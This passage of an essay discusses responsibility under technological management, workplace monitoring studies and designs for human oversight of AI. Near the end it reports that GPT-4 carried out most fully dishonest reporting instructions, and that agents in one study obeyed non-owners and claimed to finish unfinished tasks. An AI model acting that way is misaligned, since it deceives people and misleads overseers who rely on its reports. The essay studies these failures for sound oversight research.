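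| Door that stays shut | Only if the norm would have been enough to move her | Possible, but onlookers cannot tell | Only for getting round the door |

### Regulating by norms and by technological management

In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) bases a theory of regulation on the difference between norms, which concern what people ought to do, and what he calls technological management, which concerns what they can do. A regulator who uses technological management starts with a view about how people ought to behave. That view could have become a rule, but the regulator builds it into a product, a place or an automatic process instead. The people affected deal directly with what they can and cannot do, and they may never think about the rule behind it.

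Regulators can also use technology to support a rule without replacing it. Brownsword describes a range from soft to hard measures, using an example from the criminologist Pat O'Malley. A soft device warns a driver that she is speeding. A harder one sends a central registry her speed and the distance she drove at it. The hardest slows the car down or disables it. Surveillance is towards the soft end because the driver can still break the limit, although she is more likely to be caught.

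The same mechanism can count as management or as assistance depending on who controls it. Brownsword borrows an example from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, in which a house blocks the washing machine for the rest of the day once the household has used a certain amount of energy. If the government or the electricity company designs the house this way, it limits what the residents can do. If a resident programs the limit herself, Hildebrandt classes it with displays that only inform people. The machine stays off in both cases, but the resident who set the limit had her own reasons for it and can change it. A nurse who campaigned for the ward door similarly had her own reasons for wanting it, though she cannot switch it off.

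People sometimes reject technological management even when it would save lives. In the 1970s the US Department of Transportation estimated that cars that would not run until people fastened their seat belts would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries. Congress turned against the idea in 1974. Historians quoted by Brownsword say that members saw the private car as a private space, unlike a workplace with safety guards on its machines.

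### What is lost when nobody can disobey

Saving lives is a strong argument for a lock, so the objection must rest on something important if it is to succeed. Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, looks for it in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, where the state conditions a violent teenager, Alex, so that he can no longer bear to hurt anyone. The prison chaplain protests that Alex, though no longer a wrongdoer, is no longer capable of moral choice. Brownsword does not accept the chaplain's stronger claim that choosing to do wrong is better than being conditioned to do right, since Alex's victims must be alive to lead moral lives. But he does think it is better for people to do the right thing for the right reason than because they have no alternative.

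Brownsword argues that under a system of rules, citizens can contribute to the moral character of their community both by helping to decide the rules and by choosing to follow them. Complete technological management takes away both opportunities. He considers several compromises and finds a difficulty with each.

One compromise would allow technology to detect offences but never to prevent them, so that everyone could still choose to disobey. But if detection were almost certain, fear of punishment would dominate people's thinking, and moral reasons would have little influence. Brownsword recalls Plato's ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. Moral reasons matter most to someone who, like the wearer, knows that nobody will catch him. A perfectly accurate score with a heavy penalty could therefore crowd out the nurse's conscience almost as thoroughly as the door would.

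Another compromise would block only the most serious wrongs. The objection is that people have the strongest reasons to avoid these wrongs, so citizens could practise virtue only on minor matters. Technology could instead protect victims without restraining offenders, for instance with a lightweight flak jacket that nobody can pierce. Attacking someone would then do no harm, and people would find it hard to learn from the experience why it is wrong. Brownsword reaches no firm conclusion.

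The case for blocking serious harm seems stronger than he allows. A patient with a wound infection gains nothing from the nurse's opportunity to be good. The nurse also has many other opportunities every day, such as deciding how to talk to a frightened patient, so one door takes away very little. The worry becomes more serious when such devices are everywhere.

Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, argues that law assumes the people it governs can understand rules, think about them and control what they do. It would be pointless to command trees to drop their leaves on 14 October. Technological management does not need these assumptions. Lucy imagines replacing contract, property and accident law with self-executing contracts, self-enforcing electronic boundaries and vehicles that never crash. Nobody could break a contract or drive carelessly,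 so people would make fewer decisions about how to treat one another.

One reply is that people would use their agency on things they find more worthwhile. Lucy concedes that this could happen but doubts it will, because the companies behind most of the technology have so far shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. This is more a reason to distrust those companies than an objection to the door. A hospital that installed the door could give the nurse either more time with each patient or more patients.

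People can also lose their understanding of the reasons for a norm, however many decisions they still make. Brownsword discusses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's imaginary Athenians, whose laws work so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them and almost never do wrong. They cannot explain why they act as they do or why it is good. Brownsword agrees with Vallor that such people are not acting as moral beings, and he ranks the conditions for moral agency among the things regulators must protect first. But the nurse learned about infection in her training, and she still understands it when she uses the door. The Athenians do not understand the reasons for their conduct, but a hospital can teach its staff the reasons for its rules whether or not it locks its doors.

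### Does moral progress need moral struggle?

*What Do We Have to Lose?*, by the philosopher Lily Eva Frank, asks whether people would lose anything valuable if technology made it easy to be good. She defines moral technologies as anything designed to improve people morally, including drugs, reminders, and street lighting that calms aggressive crowds. She describes a "moral Shangri-La" in which a drug called Empathico helps people care about large numbers of distant victims. When an office worker starts a gossipy email to relieve stress, keyboard sensors detect this and release a faint smell of apple pie. People there rarely have to resist temptation, agonise over a decision or feel guilty afterwards.

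Frank assumes that the technologies work and that they get morality right. She asks whether a life without struggle would also lack moral progress, by which she means discovering new values or noticing overlooked harms. It might, since guilt about letting down a friend can make someone reconsider what friendship requires. Nurses suffer "moral distress" when their institution prevents them from providing what they know a patient needs, and this sometimes drives them to report bad practice. Struggle may also produce new ideas, such as nonviolent resistance, or keep people from becoming complacent.

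Frank mainly replies that moral progress has other sources, and that moral technology may even help. A doctor who gets an automatic reminder to greet her patients warmly can give more thought to whether a patient with mild dementia is competent to refuse life-saving treatment. Consistently behaving well in one area may also draw people's attention to similar cases. Frank suggests that the acceptance of gay rights in the United States helped people recognise the mistreatment of transgender people. She regards another reply, that a morally perfect society would have no progress left to make, as too optimistic.

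There is some evidence that routine duties need not take much attention. Steiny Wellsjo (2021), in *Simple Actions, Complex Habits*, analysed electronic records of 13,606 hospital workers on 123 million occasions when they were supposed to clean their hands. The average worker had 68 such occasions in a 12-hour shift. Compliance fell by 5.9 percentage points over a shift as people tired, but it fell 43 per cent less among those who usually complied than among those who usually did not, which suggests that the first group acted largely out of habit. Their conduct can still be norm-guided if they formed the habit, or keep it, because they accept the norm.

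Frank's argument is convincing for duties like this one, which nobody seriously disputes, but it is weaker where the standard may be wrong. Much moral progress comes from struggling to decide whether a rule is good, which is different from struggling to obey it. By assuming that the technology gets morality right, Frank leaves out the situation in which people most need to question the rule. A door that enforced an outdated hygiene rule would remove many of the chances staff have to discover that the rule was outdated.

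Frank also considers whether actions that a device prompts can have moral worth. A follower of Kant might say that they lack it, as the shopkeeper's honesty does, because they do not come from respect for duty. Frank answers that a reminder may prompt someone to act on a commitment they already have. A follower of Aristotle might object that virtuous people must know what they are doing. She replies that people can knowingly arrange their surroundings so that they act well without thinking about virtue each time. Both replies fit the wristband that the nurse bought for herself, but not a device whose purpose the nurse has never learned.

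### What respect for autonomy requires

Autonomy is a person's ability to govern her own life, and an employer can violate it even while getting her to do the right thing. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) hold that a fully autonomous person must have the capacity to assess reasons and act on them, and must use it. Someone who always defers to an authority, or chooses on a whim, does not use that capacity. They also include self-respect, respect from other people, and sufficient resources among the requirements for full autonomy.

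AI systems are not currently moral agents, so they cannot literally respect anyone. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare them to clocks. A clock has no duty to show the right time, but it *ought to be* such that people can read the right time from it, and clockmakers have a duty to make it so. Likewise, AI systems ought to be such that they do not obstruct people's autonomy, and the designers, users and legislators responsible for them have the matching duties. One can work out what a machine ought to be like by asking what duties a person in its place would have.

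Nudges are acceptable if whoever is responsible for them can openly declare them when asked, and the people affected can know about and accept them. The hospital should therefore be able to tell the nurse when the wristband buzzes, what it records and who sees the record. Coercion includes offers that people cannot refuse. A small bonus is not coercive, but a score that could cost a low-paid cleaner a fifth of her wages might be.

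The door directly restricts what the nurse can do, but how much this matters depends on what it stops her from doing. Laitinen and Sahlgren cite the philosopher Charles Taylor's comparison between restrictions on religious freedom, which are serious, and having to stop at a red light, which barely limits a person's autonomy. Having to clean one's hands is much more like the red light. The door is also not paternalistic, because it protects the patients and not the nurse. It would be much harder to justify a hospital locking the vending machine whenever her watch recorded too little exercise.

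A tool can fail to respect a person's autonomy even if that person chose it. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that some health trackers are manipulative because they promise self-knowledge while using undisclosed psychological techniques and comparisons with other users to drive behaviour. They also say that a system should not "send a message" that its users are incapable of governing themselves. Even if the band gives only a mild warning, an employer could break this condition by making nurses wear it while exempting surgeons.

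### What happened when hospitals issued badges

The largest test of how such a tool affects people's conduct over time took place in the United States, where 42 hospitals issued radio badges to more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units. The badges recorded when their wearers used a disinfectant dispenser. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) followed the units for more than three and a half years, covering over 20 million occasions for hand cleaning. The units started monitoring at different times, so a general trend or a public campaign could not easily explain a change that followed each start date.

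Monitoring had a large effect at first. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use rose from about 28 to 46 times a day per bed. Workers without badges did not change their habits. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above the level before monitoring. The researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to cancel the whole gain.

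Nine units stopped using badges to monitor individual caregivers' hand-washing, but the dispensers still counted how often they were used. Use in those units fell below where it had been before the badges were introduced. Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* quotes Hengchen Dai's explanation that fear of penalties may have replaced the caregivers' own motivation, leaving them with neither once the badges were gone. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out. Dai added that the study had no data on the underlying psychology.

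A simple model shows why the fall below the starting level is important. In the version without habits, Steiny Wellsjo supposes that a worker pays attention to hand cleaning with probability

a = b/d, up to a maximum of 1,

where b is how much cleaning matters to her and d is how strongly other things compete for her attention. Let d be 1 and b be 0.40, so that she cleans her hands 40 per cent of the time. Suppose monitoring adds 0.25 to b, which raises the rate to 65 per cent, and that the rate later slips to 55 per cent. If the monitoring itself has lost some of its force, because staff have noticed that nobody acts on the data, then removing it takes her back to 40 per cent. If her own motivation has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.30, removing it takes her down to 30. Only crowding out predicts a fall below the start, although neither version explains why use kept rising for 20 months.

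Habit is another possible explanation. Steiny Wellsjo found that workers were more likely to clean their hands in rooms they had visited often, and that their compliance fell by 3 percentage points when they covered a shift in another department. Habits seem to depend on cues in familiar places. If the badge replaced older cues, such as the doorway, workers would clean their hands less often after it was removed than before it was introduced, even if they cared just as much.

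The nine units are also weaker evidence than the 71, because they weren't a random sample and a hospital that gives up monitoring may have lost interest in hand hygiene more generally. The early rise followed by a decline is better supported. *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene?*, from Becker's ASC, describes a similar pattern on a rehabilitation unit in Toronto, where dispenser use rose with monitoring, fell as monitoring continued, and stopped falling when a new monitoring period began.

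The American system recorded radio signals and dispenser uses, without using AI or judging technique. The result still bears on AI tools, because staff changed their behaviour when they knew that the hospital was recording it under their names. A camera that uses AI to recognise poor handwashing gives staff the same knowledge, and they also know that it is assessing their technique. But the study does not show the effect of a tool that explains mistakes in real time, which might teach people something that lasts after the tool is removed.

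Staats and colleagues also found that the badges produced larger gains in units with stronger norms of hand hygiene, which the journal version of their study describes as units that already complied more. Monitoring seems to have worked better where it supported a norm that the staff already shared. If it simply replaced people's own standards, one would expect larger gains where norms were weaker.

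### Monitoring and rule-breaking at work

Other research suggests that monitoring can make conduct worse even while the monitoring continues. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 employees across the United States. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey could not show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first, since employers may monitor people more closely where there is already trouble.

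Thiel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They assigned a series of tasks, told half the employees that they would be working under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more. They were also more likely to say that the authority figure in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, while the others tended to take responsibility themselves. The researchers think that monitoring weakens people's sense of agency without their noticing, which makes it easier for them to act against their own standards. Their article *Stripped of agency* (2023) connects this with moral disengagement, psychologists' term for the ways people avoid judging themselves by those standards.

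Fair treatment reduced the effect. The experimenters varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether they received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. This is useful for employers to know, but part of the difference may simply be retaliation by participants who were denied the promised cash.

These findings seem to conflict with the badges, which made staff follow the rule more often for years. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring can deter specific misconduct, such as theft by restaurant workers, when the employer acts quickly on what it detects. The badges, too, targeted one action. General surveillance may do much less to prevent any particular offence while still making people feel that their conduct is somebody else's concern. If so, a hospital could see its dispenser figures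 improve and miss a decline in care that the badges do not measure.

Employers can change what they use an AI tool for. Temple University's *From worker empowerment to managerial control* summarises a case study by Detmar Straub and colleagues of a Chinese firm that introduced AI to support its salespeople, then gradually used it for surveillance and to replace workers. Similarly, a manager could start using the records of the nurse's wristband reminders to set her pay, perhaps without her knowing. *Watched but Not Seen* (2025) examines whether monitoring leaves people feeling unrecognised at work and in society. Neither study repeats Thiel and colleagues' cheating experiment with an AI monitor, so neither directly confirms or contradicts their main result.

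### Feeling less responsible and being less responsible

The people who cheated under surveillance and held the supervisor responsible were mostly mistaken. They could see that cheating was wrong, nobody made them do it, and they, not the supervisor, did the cheating. Their feeling was a belief about responsibility, and such beliefs can be false. People can also believe they are responsible when they are not, as the drone overseers did when they felt responsible for a crash that no choice could have prevented.

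The results on fairness suggest that people who cheated under monitoring could still have refrained, since treating people politely and paying them on time does not teach them how not to cheat. If monitoring reduced their control by changing them without their noticing, that may be a reason to blame them somewhat less, as we do with people under pressure. An employer who knows about these effects and monitors staff disrespectfully anyway is also answerable for the result, but the staff who cheat are no less answerable for what they do.

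A tool reduces a person's real capacity when she would fail even if she were trying. Suppose the hospital takes back the wristbands. One nurse thinks that nobody is counting any more and walks past the dispenser. She is still able to clean her hands and has lost only a motive, so she is fully to blame. Another nurse cares as much as ever, but for three years she has relied on her wristband's buzz as the cue to clean her hands. For the first few weeks, she keeps reaching the bedside before she remembers. She still has the general ability, but she is less able to notice each occasion for using it, so she deserves less blame for her lapses.

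A third nurse trained entirely on wards with locking doors and never learned when to clean her hands without one. When she moves to a clinic with ordinary doors, her position is like that of Vallor's Athenians. She has not lost the understanding, because she never acquired it, and the people who trained her are more responsible than she is. But if she knows she has this gap, she can ask somebody.

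The second nurse's responsibility also depends on what she could have done beforehand. If she bought the wristband herself and noticed that she had stopped remembering without it, she had a reason to practise without it now and then, or at least to keep it charged. If the hospital imposed the bands and withdrew them overnight, she had no chance to prepare, and much of the blame for the missed cleanings moves to the managers, who could have announced the date, put up signs by the beds and switched the bands off one shift at a time.

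The fall in the nine units could have come from the first kind of nurse, the second, or both. A hospital could find out by removing the badges and asking staff to make a special effort for a week. If cleaning recovered at once, most had probably stopped bothering. If it stayed low even though they were trying, they would have lost some of their ability to remember, and the hospital should help them regain it before disciplining anyone.

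## Design conditions that keep responsibility with people

Before anything goes wrong, managers and designers decide how people will use a tool, as the hospital did with its wristbands. These decisions affect whether anyone can answer for what the tool does. The best-known standard for making them is meaningful human control.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from political and legal debates about autonomous weapons. Many participants agreed that humans should keep some control, but not on what would make it meaningful. A person with a stop button has some control, but she can't know when to press it if the system gives her no way to judge its recommendations.

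In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, which they adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, state them roughly as follows:

- **Tracking.** The system, including the people who work with it, responds to the moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
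- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, and one can trace its behaviour and effects back to that understanding.

A benefits system tracks the right reasons if its decisions respond to changes in relevant facts and not to changes in irrelevant ones. One can test this by changing a single fact in a file and seeing whether the decision changes. A higher rent should make a difference if the rules make rent relevant, but a different nationality should not if the rules give it no weight. The Dutch childcare benefits model would have failed this test for years.

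A system can pass every such test and still fail the tracing condition. Suppose the engineers who built it know nothing about benefits law, and the officials who know the law have no idea how the software works. Its decisions may be right, but nobody understands it well enough to answer for them. (Tracing in this sense concerns understanding. It is related to tracing blame back to an earlier choice, like the student's trip to the cinema, but it is a different idea.)

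### Near and distant reasons

A single action usually has many reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, quotes an example from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio about a car that steers right. The driver wants to leave the motorway, but she also wants to get home, go to bed early and do her job well the next day. Proximal reasons are simpler and closer in time to the action, while distal reasons include long-term plans and values.

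A system can respond perfectly to near reasons but not to distant ones. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and merge correctly, yet fail to follow its owner's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A benefits system may have a correct reason for each document it requests, yet request so many that families give up on money they are entitled to.

Veluwenkamp also distinguishes motivating reasons, which move people to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella, but no normative reason. He argues that meaningful control requires a system to track normative reasons. For example, a director worried about headlines may want fewer payments after every newspaper story about fraud. A system that refused more claims whenever she worried would track her motives, but not the normative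 reasons for paying or refusing a claim.

Veluwenkamp himself points out a difficulty with this. Many consequentialists think that good reasons are the same for everyone. If so, a system that tracks them does not track any particular person's reasons, and tracking cannot help show who is responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. Everyone may agree that students need supervision, but giving it is their supervisor's job. The reply works where roles are clear, so an organisation that wants meaningful control has to decide who has which role.

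In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that the debate has focused too much on finding someone responsible. They deny that there are cases where blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. In their view, either the harm was an accident or somebody is indirectly to blame for an earlier choice. They see the real danger as a control gap, where a machine has causal control over something without the moral control it ought to have or imitate. People have a duty to close such gaps, and meaningful human control is one of several ways to do it. The warning is useful because naming an official to blame for every error does not by itself make errors less likely. But preventing harm and keeping someone responsible often require the same design. A reviewer who can recognise the reasons against a decision and reverse it can both prevent the harm and answer for what she did.

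### Ability, authority and responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into practical requirements. One of these, which they take from Frank Flemisch and his co-authors, is an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A car that warns its driver only at the last second reduces her ability to steer it to safety, however well she drives. Authority is what a person's position or the system's design allows them to control. People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and be responsible only for what they have the authority to control.

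The argument for this is a version of "ought implies can" that requires opportunity as well as skill. The ordering also explains what was wrong in the Uber case. The employee had the authority to brake and bore the criminal liability, but 19 uneventful minutes are enough to weaken most people's attention. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe software that scores recorded job interviews on candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Nobody explains the scores to the employer, so a manager who signs off the resulting list has final authority over whom to hire but little ability to use it well.

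The benefits reviewer may reverse any of the 600 decisions but can check only 120, so her authority is greater than her ability. She should keep her authority over the other 480, even though the ordering taken literally would remove it, because she doesn't know in advance which files she will need to open. It makes more sense to apply the first half of the ordering to each decision separately, so that she has the skill, the file and four minutes for whichever one she chooses. The limit of 120 then applies to what she is responsible for checking.

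A more serious weakness is that the ordering only sets an upper limit, so an agency could satisfy it by making nobody responsible for anything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues guard against this by also requiring explicit links between the system's actions and human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and investigators should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it. An agency that limits the reviewer's responsibility to 120 checks must therefore also record who decided to leave 480 decisions unchecked.

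### Reasons to doubt the tool

A person can judge a tool's verdict only if she has access to information that might count against it. Philosophers call such information a defeater. Some defeaters are evidence that the verdict is false, such as an embassy letter confirming that a passport flagged as forged is genuine. Others show that the tool is unreliable in this case, as when a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them receives a picture taken on grass.

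Operator contestability is the condition that the person using a tool can find such reasons and has the standing, time and skill to act on them. It follows from the idea of rational responsibility, because people cannot respond to reasons that the design hides from them. It also shows that the "epistemic niche" van den Hoven describes depends partly on design, since an organisation can often make a system less opaque or give its staff more time.

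Suppose the system at the emergency desk marks 100 people's papers as forged in a year and is wrong about 5 of them. A reviewer who knows only this has to assume a 5 per cent chance of error for every verdict. Now suppose 8 of the 100 people had passports from an old print series, and 4 of those passports were genuine. If the screen shows the print series, she knows the chance of error is 50 per cent for these 8 and about 1.1 per cent for the other 92. She has good reason to look further into the first group and to defer to the system on the second.

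She also needs permission to make an emergency payment when she has such a doubt, without having it recorded as a mistake. If two minutes is too short to telephone the passport office, she needs another option, such as issuing the hostel voucher. The man at the desk may know more about his passport than anyone else, so giving him a proper chance to object helps her too. Baum and colleagues point out that people in his position need recognised standing and resources before they can contest a decision.

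The evidence that more information helps is mixed. The redesigned display for computer-using agents did not make people meaningfully more accurate, and a reviewer with the power to override may trust her own skill too much, as Douer and Meyer's participants did. These findings are a strong objection to adding explanations without checking that they help, but a weaker one to information like the print series, which separates verdicts that are probably right from those that may well be wrong. The agency can also check whether the reviewer's overrides were correct, and remove a display that only makes her feel better informed.

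### Stating the norm explicitly

So far the norm has been fixed, but people who delegate work to an AI system also have to tell it what to aim for. The way they do this can affect how honestly they behave.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally. In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten private die rolls and earned one to six US cents for each, depending on the number reported. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing one of three sets of training examples, or setting a seven-position dial that ranged from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

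| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a broad goal | 12–16% |

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, gives the range for the broad goal, which covers two experiments. The second had 801 participants, and those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they behaved much like the people who had no choice.

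Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. A person who cheats by writing rules has to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6". With the dial, she can choose profit as the goal without specifying how the machine should achieve it.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted honesty. Only the accuracy end of the dial was fully honest, so a person who picked one of the seven positions at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. But people did not pick at random, since between a third and a half of those who were dishonest chose maximum profit, compared with the one in six expected from a random choice among the other six positions. The difference between the groups also remained when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

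People do not always ask for more cheating when they delegate to a machine than when they delegate to a person. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions were dishonest by the writers' own account, with no clear difference between those for machines and those for human agents. In a later experiment, people earned money and then declared it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85 per cent.

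The human and AI agents themselves differed much more. According to the Max Planck Institute's summary, human agents carried out 42 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, and GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The language models tested were released in 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well.

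These results are a good reason to make people state norms explicitly. A manager who tells a benefits system to "reduce spending" may get wrongful refusals that she would never have requested in writing. If she has to specify which evidence justifies a refusal, she must either write a defensible rule or notice that the rule she is writing is bad. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want designers to define what a system *ought* to do as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can injure people, but it ought to be used to drive in nails.

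However, nobody can write down every norm and exception in advance. Baum and colleagues give the example of a researcher who normally turns down unexpected requests from journalists, but may not do so when the journalist is someone she has worked with for years. They conclude that people should write down the reasons they can already identify, mark the points they are unsure about, and revise the document as new cases arise. Explicit rules also don't make people honest. A quarter of those who wrote rules cheated, compared with 5 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves. But someone who has written a dishonest rule cannot plausibly claim that the machine misunderstood them.

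### Oversight before and after the action

If an AI agent takes dozens of small actions an hour, an overseer who approves each one loses the benefit of using it. But if she waits until a harmful pattern is visible, it may be too late. Baum and colleagues therefore propose *anticipatory* oversight, in which a person sets the conditions for the agent's work beforehand and inspects the results afterwards.

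The engineer Thomas Sheridan says supervisors of automated systems do five things: plan the task, teach the machine, monitor it, intervene, and learn from the result. Monitoring becomes harder as automation increases, so more of the supervisor's work has to go into planning, teaching and learning.

Their main example is a "secretary agent". The leader of a research group lets an AI agent sort her correspondence, draft replies, arrange meetings and decline unimportant requests. Suppose that in one week it declines 12 of 20 requests from students and 16 of 80 from other people. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, for example because the slot is already full. But the agent has declined 60 per cent of the students' requests and only 20 per cent of the others, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers supervising students one of her main duties, yet she could have read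 any single refusal without noticing a problem.

Before the agent starts, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It contains four kinds of content:

- **Purposes**, such as keeping her correspondence up to date, and which purpose comes first when two conflict.
- **Limits on authority**, such as a ban on sending unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- **Considerations** for cases the rules do not settle, such as the importance of supervising students.
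- **Triggers** for handing a matter back to her, such as a week in which the agent declines students twice as often as other people.

She then reads a summary of what the agent did, compares it with the agenda, and revises the agenda for the following week. Live intervention is still useful, but mostly when a trigger prompts it.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this can fail. The table applies them to the secretary agent.

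| Failure | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never writes that students matter | The research leader |
| Translation | The software turns "students usually come first" into a rule without exceptions | The provider of the system |
| Compliance | The agent sends out manuscripts despite the ban | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's record with the agenda | The leader, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

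The duty to write and revise an agenda resembles van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility, since the person who holds it fulfils it by creating the conditions for the work to go well. Baum and colleagues go further and argue that, for someone in this role, guarding against the agent's mistakes means creating those conditions properly, which includes deciding not to use an agent that nobody can oversee.

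The agenda and the inspection reports may create an illusion of control, because an organisation could produce them all without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre and admit that their account cannot prevent it, though they think it makes the illusion easier to detect. The idea of tracking suggests one test. If the leader changes the agenda so that students come first, the agent should decline fewer students the following week. If its behaviour stays the same whatever she writes, the agenda gives her no real control over the agent.

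Some evidence also suggests that today's agents are not ready for this kind of oversight. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which researchers attacked working agents and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Inspection is of little use if it relies on an agent's own account of its work, so the leader needs records from the mail system itself. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents can meet the requirements. That conclusion is consistent, but it also means nobody has yet shown the full approach working in practice.

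### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues hold that the leader is answerable even if none of the four failures occurs. Suppose the agenda was sensible, the agent followed it, and the leader inspected its work, but a confidential manuscript still leaked in a way that nobody could have foreseen. She is answerable for the leak under Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability, which he applied to the case of the blameless lorry driver.

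The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable only if she had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened, and that nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that although the leader could not have responded at the moment of the leak, she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. By taking them, she was already responding to the reasons against this kind of harm, so others can properly ask her what she did.

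This is plausible for someone who chose to use an agent and wrote its agenda. It is much less plausible for a benefits reviewer whose agency chose the system, the caseload and the rules, because she had little earlier opportunity to prevent anything. Baum and colleagues recognise that an employer's policies may limit what a person can put in an agenda, and they restrict their account to a single person in charge. The natural extension is that whoever sets the conditions must answer for them, which agrees with the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility.

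Strict answerability also depends on people not treating a request for an explanation as blame. If the leader has a complete justification, nothing more should follow. But at the Israeli cheese factory, colleagues could blame an employee either for following a doubtful alarm or for checking it. In an organisation like that, a duty to explain every accident could easily become a way of punishing people for bad luck. One precaution is to have someone other than the employee's manager hear the explanation.

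### Checking the overseers

All the conditions so far depend on overseers who do their job reasonably well. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Johann Laux starts from evidence that many do not, because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and borrows a solution from democratic theory. Democracies limit officials' terms and powers and let courts review their actions, rather than relying on officials to be good.

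Laux derives six principles from this. At the benefits agency, they might work as follows:

- **Justification.** The reviewer records her reasons for upholding or reversing a decision.
- **Periodic mandates.** Her appointment as overseer comes up for renewal, so that the agency has to consider whether the arrangement still works.
- **Collective decisions.** Two or more people decide the most serious cases.
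- **Limited competence.** She does not also choose the software or assess its supplier.
- **Accountability.** Courts or a complaints body can examine her decisions.
- **Transparency.** The agency publishes how many errors its reviewers find and how many they miss.

The agency has to measure the last figure before it can publish it. Suppose it places five wrong decisions it has prepared among the reviewer's files each day, so that she has seen 100 after 20 working days. If she caught 90, her true detection rate is probably within about six percentage points of 90 per cent. The test files replace five of the unflagged files she would otherwise have sampled, so she can expect to miss about 0.06 real errors a day, or one every 18 working days. They also make errors more common in the files she reviews, which should help her notice the real ones.

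A second reviewer is more useful working from the original documents than relying on the same system-generated summary as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent. But if 5 per cent of errors are invisible to anyone who relies on the summary, and the reviewers' other misses are independent, both will miss about 5.3 per cent.

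Gaube and colleagues' paper from the 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, supports a similar division of work. The distinction between real-time and systemic oversight comes from this paper. It also recognises that real-time oversight of highly autonomous systems may be impossible, and recommends research on guardrails that people set before a system starts. If the agency gives these jobs to different people, someone else can notice a mistake by the reviewer.

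Distrust can also do damage. Thiel and colleagues' experiment suggests that an agency that tests its reviewers in secret and punishes each miss could weaken the sense of responsibility it wants to protect. Fair treatment seemed to help, so the agency should tell reviewers that it uses test files and treat a low score first as a sign that the caseload or the screen needs changing. The people who run the tests need checking too, and several checkers who make different mistakes will together catch more than one whom everybody trusts.

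### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that decide claims for public benefits and systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate staff. The benefits agency's system would normally count as high-risk, and a hospital camera that uses AI to score nurses' handwashing might too.

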